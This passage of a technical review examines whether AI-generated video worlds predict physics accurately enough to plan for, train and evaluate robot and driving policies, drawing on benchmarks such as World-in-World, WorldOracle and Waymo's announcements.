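| Tidying loose objects | objects that vanish, multiply or move while hidden | object permanence | slow falls |
| Pushing or striking objects | a hard push that has the effect of a gentle one | paired actions of different force, momentum | wrong reflections |
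| Driving on snow | friction with too little effect on braking | paired road surfaces, friction in real units | wrong ripples in a puddle |
| Carrying things between rooms | wrong turning angles, rooms that change | action-consistency with real distances, return visits | slow falls |
| Choosing between a safe and a risky route | accidents that are too rare or too common | outcome frequencies over many runs | inexact motion after an accident |

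Relational tests aren't listed for catching because a world with the wrong gravity can pass them. Average scores over many physical laws are of little use for any of the six, since a high score for liquids can offset a low one for falling objects, and only the score for falling objects matters for the catching robot.

The effect of physical errors depends on how the agent uses the simulator as well as on the task. Training gives the agent the most time to find the simulator's errors, so a test on ordinary scenes before training may miss the errors that the finished policy depends on. A more relevant test would cover the situations that the trained agent seeks out. A planner that replans often can tolerate drift, but it needs the simulator to predict the differences between the outcomes of its actions correctly. For example, if the simulator overestimates the time for every route by 10 seconds,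 the planner still chooses the fastest.

When a simulator is used to test finished policies, a physical error can reverse their ranking even if every frame looks real. Suppose two driving programs approach a crossing at 15 metres per second on snow, and one starts braking 30 metres before the crossing and the other 60. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of a dry road, a car stops in v²/(2μg), or about 16 metres. With 0.2, as on snow, it needs about 57. A simulator that draws the snow but brakes the car as if the road were dry, as one generator did in the tests by Cai and colleagues, would show both programs stopping in time, and the late braker would look better because it loses less time. On real snow, the late braker would enter the crossing at more than 10 metres per second.

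An error that affects both programs equally would not change their ranking. If the simulator overstated each program's success rate by 10 percentage points, the company would still pick the better one, but it couldn't tell whether that program was safe enough to put on the road.

When researchers can't tell in advance which errors matter, they can sometimes find out by correcting part of a model's rollout. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) describes a method that replaces individual steps with the true ones and compares the effect with replacing the same number of random steps. If replacing the step where a gripper touches a cup corrects the predicted reward, and replacing a random step doesn't, the error at contact is the one to fix. Researchers can get the true steps from a conventional simulator or a recording of the same actions, but they can't use the method on a generated world that has no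 real counterpart.

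## What happened when agents were trained, planned for and tested in generated worlds?

In a closed-loop test, an agent acts on a model's predictions and researchers count how often it completes its task, so they don't have to guess which physical errors matter. Engineers have used generated video in this way to plan a robot's next move, train policies and test finished ones. In several of these experiments, though, the agent ultimately acts in a conventional simulator or a video game, so its success doesn't show that the method works on a physical robot.

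### Planning with predicted video

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same planner with each of 11 video and image models. At each step, a policy proposes several sequences of actions, and software converts each one into an input the model accepts, such as a sentence, a camera path or a list of commands. The model then generates what the agent would see if it carried out each sequence. The planner picks the sequence with the best predicted result, the agent acts on it, the actual outcome is observed, and the process repeats.

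Three of the four tasks take place in 3D scans of real buildings. The agent has to recognise an object that is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle (551 episodes), find the spot where a photograph was taken (144 episodes), or explore a building and answer questions about it (184 questions). The fourth task tests a simulated robot arm on four kinds of manipulation, with 50 runs of each.

The table shows results for a planner whose proposals come from a vision-language model. "Adapted" means the researchers trained the video model further on examples of actions and the views that followed. For the building tasks, these examples came from buildings that weren't in the test.

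| Video model used by the planner | Recognition | Navigation | Question score | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 45.7 | 44.5% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 57.7% | 40.3% | 46.9 | 44.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion, adapted | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.4 | 46.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4% | 36.8% | 46.6 | 44.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2, adapted | 60.3% | 41.7% | 46.5 | 45.0% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 45.7 | 44.0% |
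| Wan 2.1, adapted | 62.6% | 45.1% | 48.2 | – |
| Runway Gen4 | 64.8% | – | – | – |

Predicted video clearly helped with recognition and, after adaptation, with navigation, but it barely helped with the robot arm. The best success rate with the arm was 46.5 per cent, which is four more successes in 200 runs than the planner achieved without video, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arm's movement and contact between objects are harder to predict than a change of view.

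The robot arm task is also the only one of the four that tests much physics. In the other three, only the camera moves, so a useful model has to get perspective and room layout right but never has to predict a fall or a collision. *World-in-World* is therefore good evidence that video models can help an agent look around, but weak evidence that they can help it handle objects.

A weaker arm policy seemed to gain far more. Its success rate rose from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent when the planner used the adapted Stable Video Diffusion. A poor policy makes many bad proposals, and even a rough prediction may be enough to reject them. But the vision-language model achieved the same 44.7 per cent without any predicted video.

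Zhang and colleagues also compared recognition success with the video's visual quality and controllability. They measured visual quality with two networks trained to predict which pictures people prefer. To measure controllability, they compared the predicted view with the true view after the same action, using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Success rose with controllability but not reliably with visual quality, and the researchers conclude that controllability matters more.

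That is plausible, but the paper's controllability score rewards any resemblance to the true view, including the right furniture behind a door, so it is closer to a general forecasting score than to a pure measure of whether the model obeys commands. Runway Gen4's result also complicates the paper's claim that adapting a model is more effective than switching to a better one. Runway Gen4 took its instructions as text and was not adapted, yet it had the highest recognition score. The claim is better supported among the open models. The larger Wan 2.2, which had been trained on far more internet video than Wan 2.1, did about equally well after both had trained on 40,000 examples.

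Letting the planner compare more options, with an average of 11 predictions per episode instead of 3, also raised recognition with the adapted Stable Video Diffusion from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. The longer search doesn't seem to have led it to exploit the model's errors, probably because the planner kept checking the true view.

A low score in such a test can have causes other than the video model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that closed-loop success also depends on exploration, the choice of reward and the search method. If the vision-language model never proposes a workable way to grip an object, the arm will fail even if the video model predicts the result of every proposal perfectly. Running the same planner with the simulator's outcomes in place of generated video would show how much of the arm's failure comes from prediction.

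### Turning generated video into robot movements

An engineer can also have a video generator show a robot doing the task, instead of choosing among proposals. An inverse dynamics model then estimates the action that leads from each frame to the next, and a physical robot carries out those actions.

The January 2026 benchmark Wow-wo-val first scores video generators on several abilities, using 609 samples of robot manipulation. The generators scored 17.27 out of 100 on long-horizon planning and at best 68.02 on physical consistency. For the final test, the researchers recovered actions from the generated videos and executed them on a real robot. Most generators had a success rate of about zero. The exception was WoW, a model from a team that overlaps with the benchmark's, which succeeded 40.74 per cent of the time.

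The inverse dynamics model, which translates video into robot actions, may also be at fault for the failures in Wow-wo-val, particularly if the generated arm looks slightly different from the ones in its training data. A physical consistency score in the sixties therefore doesn't prove that a video is worthless to a robot. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with generated futures that had led to almost no successful executions. With an inverse dynamics model that works in the camera's frame of reference, success on unseen tasks reached 47 per cent. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this doesn't explain the Wow-wo-val result, but it shows that near-zero success can come from the translation into actions rather than the video.

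Newer systems, called world-action models, avoid a separate translation step by predicting the coming video and the robot's movements together. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that existing models of this kind often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings and then act on it. Chen attributes this to video models that weren't optimised for manipulation and to action components that damage the video model when added carelessly. Chen's system, VPP2, followed instructions in its predicted videos 11.0 percentage points more often than the largest Cosmos 3 model. On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, it beat the strongest competing policy by 18.5 points on tasks it hadn't practised. VPP2 also differs from its competitors in its training data and action module, so the comparison can't show that better prediction caused the better action.

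NVIDIA's GR00T 2 is another world-action model built on Cosmos. In a test of 50 tasks on real robots, it succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts without any demonstration on the robot, 71 per cent after one demonstration per task and 95 per cent after five. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model already exceeded 80 per cent after five demonstrations. This selection partly explains the 95 per cent, and the other two figures are probably too high for robot tasks in general. The researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a half-turned screw.

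Some of GR00T 2's best results depend on a second program, a reasoning model that divides the work into steps and checks progress. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that robots built three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with the reasoning model, and in 71 to 84 without it. GR00T 2 is strong evidence that learning to predict video can support control of a real machine, but not that training inside a generated world works, because its training data were mostly real recordings, including 402,730 hours of video from people wearing head-mounted cameras.

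### Practising inside a generated world

In the most ambitious use, the agent practises only in the model's world until it is tested in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game showed that this can fail badly. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, had more success with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, a much more complicated game.

Researchers trained a world model on recordings of people playing Minecraft. An agent then practised only inside that model. Its goal was to find diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions and requires the player to make a series of tools in order. In the actual game, the agent made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed, in 29 per cent of runs and obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings.

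The training may have transferred partly because the method penalised the agent for straying too far from human play. This kept it mostly in situations that the recordings covered, where the model was likely to be accurate, and gave it fewer chances to use tricks like the one that put out fireballs. The agent did have to succeed in the actual game, but Minecraft follows fixed rules and has no friction or slipping grip, so the result is weak evidence about training a robot.

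Google DeepMind has also put agents into worlds made by Genie 3. Its SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent based on the Gemini language model that plays 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 could orient itself in newly generated worlds, follow instructions there and improve through its own practice. During this practice, Gemini sets the tasks and estimates the reward. This shows that an agent can operate in a generated world, but it doesn't test the world's physics. If a door that should be locked opens, the agent can walk through and still earn its reward.

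The gains on physical robots come from more cautious methods. In *DreamGen* (2025), Jang, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities adapted a video generator to a particular robot, generated videos of it doing new things, estimated the robot's actions from them and trained a policy on the videos and actions. A humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours this way, although the demonstrations people had given by remote control covered only one pick-and-place task. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), Guo, Shi and colleagues ran an existing policy in a generated world that responds to its actions, then trained it on the successful runs. On a real robot arm, the policy's success rate on the chosen tasks rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent.

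In both cases the policy imitates selected videos rather than searching freely for whatever earns the most reward, so it has little opportunity to exploit errors in the model. It can still learn from those errors. If a generated gripper closes beside a cup and the cup rises anyway, the video looks like a success and may teach the robot to close its gripper in the wrong place. The improvement on real robots suggests that such videos didn't dominate the training data. Amigo and colleagues did let their robot policies optimise a reward, but only in a simulator that the researchers repeatedly corrected.

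### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

A company with several versions of a robot policy would like to compare them without running each one hundreds of times on a physical robot. As with the driving programs, simulated tests may correctly show which version is best but give the wrong success rate for it.

The largest published check is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025). The team adapted its Veo video generator to respond to robot actions and keep several camera views consistent. They ran eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, in the generated world and in more than 1,600 trials on hardware. They also edited the starting images to add new objects or backgrounds, and searched for unsafe behaviour.

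The team reports that the simulator accurately predicts the policies' relative performance, meaning their order, in both familiar and altered scenes. If the researchers had divided 1,600 real trials evenly, each policy would have had 200, and a measured success rate near 50 per cent would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Even tests on the real robot therefore couldn't confidently rank two policies that differ by less than that.

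Results for GR00T 2 show how much a simulation's accuracy in ranking policies can differ from its accuracy in predicting their success rates. NVIDIA varied the share of human video in the training data and tested the policies on 72 tasks, both on a robot and in what *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* calls a video simulation.

| Human video used in training | Success in the simulation | Success on the robot |
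|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 50% |
| All of it | 77% | 70% |

The simulation correctly ranks the policy trained with human video above the other policy. But it overstates that policy's success rate by 7 points and the other's by 14, so it shows a gain of 13 points when the real gain was 20.

A simulator that sometimes turns failures into successes would produce this pattern. Let p be a policy's real success rate and h the chance that the simulator shows a failed attempt as a success. If it never makes the opposite mistake, the simulated success rate is

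q = p + (1 − p)h

If h is about a quarter, real rates of 50 and 70 per cent become 62.5 and 77.5 per cent, close to NVIDIA's figures. But the match doesn't prove this explanation, because a simulation that made every task slightly easier than in reality could produce similar numbers.

If h is the same for all policies, the simulator ranks them correctly, because the gap between any two success rates is multiplied by 1 − h and keeps its sign. But h may depend on how a policy fails. Suppose policy A succeeds 60 per cent of the time in reality and policy B 40 per cent. When A fails, it usually misses the object by a wide margin, and the simulator turns only 20 per cent of its failures into successes. When B fails, its gripper closes just beside the object, and the simulator turns 70 per cent of its failures into successes. The simulated success rates are then 68 per cent for A and 82 per cent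 for B, so the company would pick the worse policy.

*World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark in which researchers from Princeton, NVIDIA, the robot maker AgiBot and other institutions found this kind of error. They gave seven world models the real starting situation and the robot's actions, then compared the predictions with what had happened. In one recording, an arm reaches for a piece of fruit and misses, but a model showed the gripper lifting the fruit. On recordings from AgiBot's G2 robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling.

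O’Shei attributes the false grasps to the training data. Demonstrations mostly show robots succeeding, so when a gripper closes near an object, the object nearly always moves with it. Predicting that it will move is therefore a good way to forecast demonstration videos, but a poor way to predict what a particular action would do. The forecasting and intervention readings of the world-simulator claim differ in the same way.

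The false grasps would make a closed-loop test less accurate in a further way, because the policy bases its next actions on the generated video. A policy that detects an empty gripper and tries again could be much better on a real robot than one that carries on regardless, but the two would look equally good in a generated world where no grasp ever fails.

Errors also built up over longer tasks such as hanging a towel. Cosmos 3 scored 53.99 for the first 30 seconds and 26.60 over complete recordings, and a model called DreamDojo fell from 50.56 to 27.08. GE-Sim 2.0 fell only from 73.86 to 63.33, which shows that a long task doesn't have to halve a model's score. Its developer, AgiBot, helped to build the benchmark and makes the robot in some of the recordings, so the model's lead may partly reflect familiarity with that robot.

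### What Waymo has published

Driving is where a company most openly links a generated world to safety. Waymo says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in simulation. It also says the Waymo World Model will create "a more rigorous safety benchmark" for rare events. The simulated miles cover Waymo's whole simulation programme, so they aren't a track record for the new model.

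Engineers can start a simulation from a recorded event and have the model generate what happens next, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what the car's own cameras and laser scanners would have recorded. They can also specify the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. If an engineer specifies that a van gives way, the test shows how Waymo's software responds, and the model doesn't have to predict whether a real van would give way.

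The announcement includes many video examples but no accuracy figures. It doesn't report how often a simulated drive ends the same way as a real one, whether the simulator ranks versions of the driving software correctly, or how far a simulated car travels before stopping on snow. Waymo could check simulations of ordinary drives by replaying recordings the model hasn't seen. But it has hardly any recordings of encounters with elephants or tornadoes to compare with, and these are the cases where it most needs a generated world.

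Waymo's announcement gives no validation figures, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well success in a simulated drive predicts safety on the road. Waymo may have done the validation without including the results in the announcement.

### Letting a physics engine handle contact

An engineer can let a network predict a grasp or, if they don't trust it to, have a conventional physics engine compute the grasp instead. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes models that NVIDIA released for both approaches in November 2026. With Sim-Transfer, a physics engine computes the contacts between objects, their distance from the camera and their outlines, and the network turns these into realistic camera images. Sim-Bimanual has no physics engine and takes 59 values describing the joints of a two-armed robot to predict the coming frames.

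The fruit example from WorldOracle shows the advantage of the hybrid. If the gripper misses, the engine calculates that the fruit is still on the table and passes its position to the network. The network might draw the fruit badly, but it doesn't have to predict whether the grasp succeeded. The engine also tracks hidden objects and applies the same gravity to every fall. Sim-Bimanual has to learn all of this from video. NVIDIA trained its new models on their own generated frames to reduce drift, but this training gives them no information about contact.

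O'Shei considers the hybrid far more reliable for checking robot policies. His reasoning is sound, but the claim is a judgment, not a measured result. As he notes, the real test is whether policies trained in these simulations work on physical machines.

Physics engines also make errors, and these are worst on the tasks where robots most need help. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* compares walking with hammering. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in a conventional simulation, and it walked in the real world without further changes. A policy for hammering a nail is much harder to transfer, because the simulation has to reproduce the forces and friction between the hammer and the hand. If these are even slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails in reality. Ropes, balloons and half-full wine glasses are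 also difficult to simulate. A hybrid simulation would make a rope look more realistic than the engine's own graphics do, but it wouldn't make the rope move more accurately.

The hybrid also needs someone to describe the scene to the engine, including each object's shape, mass and friction. A fully generated world needs only a picture or a sentence, which is much of its appeal. Describing the scene is little extra work for a sorting robot that handles 20 known parts, but it could be impractical for a car that might meet anything.

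### Which physics scores predict success

Most benchmarks of generated physics have been checked against human opinion. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such benchmark for robot videos, RBench, and uses it to test 25 video models. RBench has 650 cases covering five kinds of task and four kinds of robot. AI judges check frames sampled from each clip for faults such as floating parts, objects that appear from nowhere, and objects that move with a gripper that isn't touching them. To penalise clips in which little happens, software also tracks points on the robot and averages min(D, 1) over all frames, where D is the robot's mean movement in a frame after discounting the camera's motion.

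RBench's scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with human evaluations. This shows that the benchmark can replace human raters, but not that a higher-scoring model would help a robot. NVIDIA says Cosmos 3 leads the RBench leaderboard, but the model scored only 45.4 in WorldOracle for the objects the robot was handling.

The two results are compatible because the tests require different outputs. In RBench, a model receives a picture and an instruction, and should generate a video of the robot completing the task. In WorldOracle, it receives a list of actions, and should show the robot failing if those actions miss the fruit. A model that always shows robots succeeding could do well on RBench but would be useless for testing a policy.

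The next table lists the evidence that connects a score with an agent's success, alongside scores checked in other ways.

| Score | What researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive pictures (*World-in-World*) | success at recognition in a simulator | no reliable link |
| Similarity to the true view after an action (*World-in-World*) | success at recognition in a simulator | higher scores went with more success |
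| Instruction following and plausible physics (*DreamGen*) | success of policies trained on the videos | strong correlation |
| Physical consistency and other abilities (Wow-wo-val) | execution of recovered actions on a robot | success near zero for most generators |
| RBench | human ratings | rank correlation of 0.96 |

The *DreamGen* result comes closest to showing that better physics makes a better robot. But its benchmark combines physics with instruction following, and a video of the wrong task would be poor training data even if its physics were accurate. The correlation also covers only a handful of generators. It supports using the combined score to choose a generator for training videos, but provides little evidence about whether the same score would identify a good simulator for testing.

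The developers of the more exact measurements did not check them against an agent's success. Thozhiyoor and colleagues' gravity and two-ball tests, the momentum scores for colliding balls and cars, and the permanence scores in PVBench all measure properties that a robot could plausibly need, but they were checked against human ratings, real recordings or simulations with known answers. A catching robot would almost certainly do badly in a world with the wrong gravity, but that conclusion comes from calculation, not from an experiment with a generated world.

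Robotics researchers have begun to score the simulators by their effect on decisions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that checking whether a model ranks policies correctly and estimates their value accurately is more informative than comparing pixels. It cites WorldArena, a benchmark that rates how models' videos look and also tests the models as sources of training data, as testing grounds for policies and as aids to planning. These scores are closer to what an engineer needs, but they apply only to the tasks and policies tested. A model that ranks five table-top policies correctly may still rank a sixth incorrectly if it involves pouring water.
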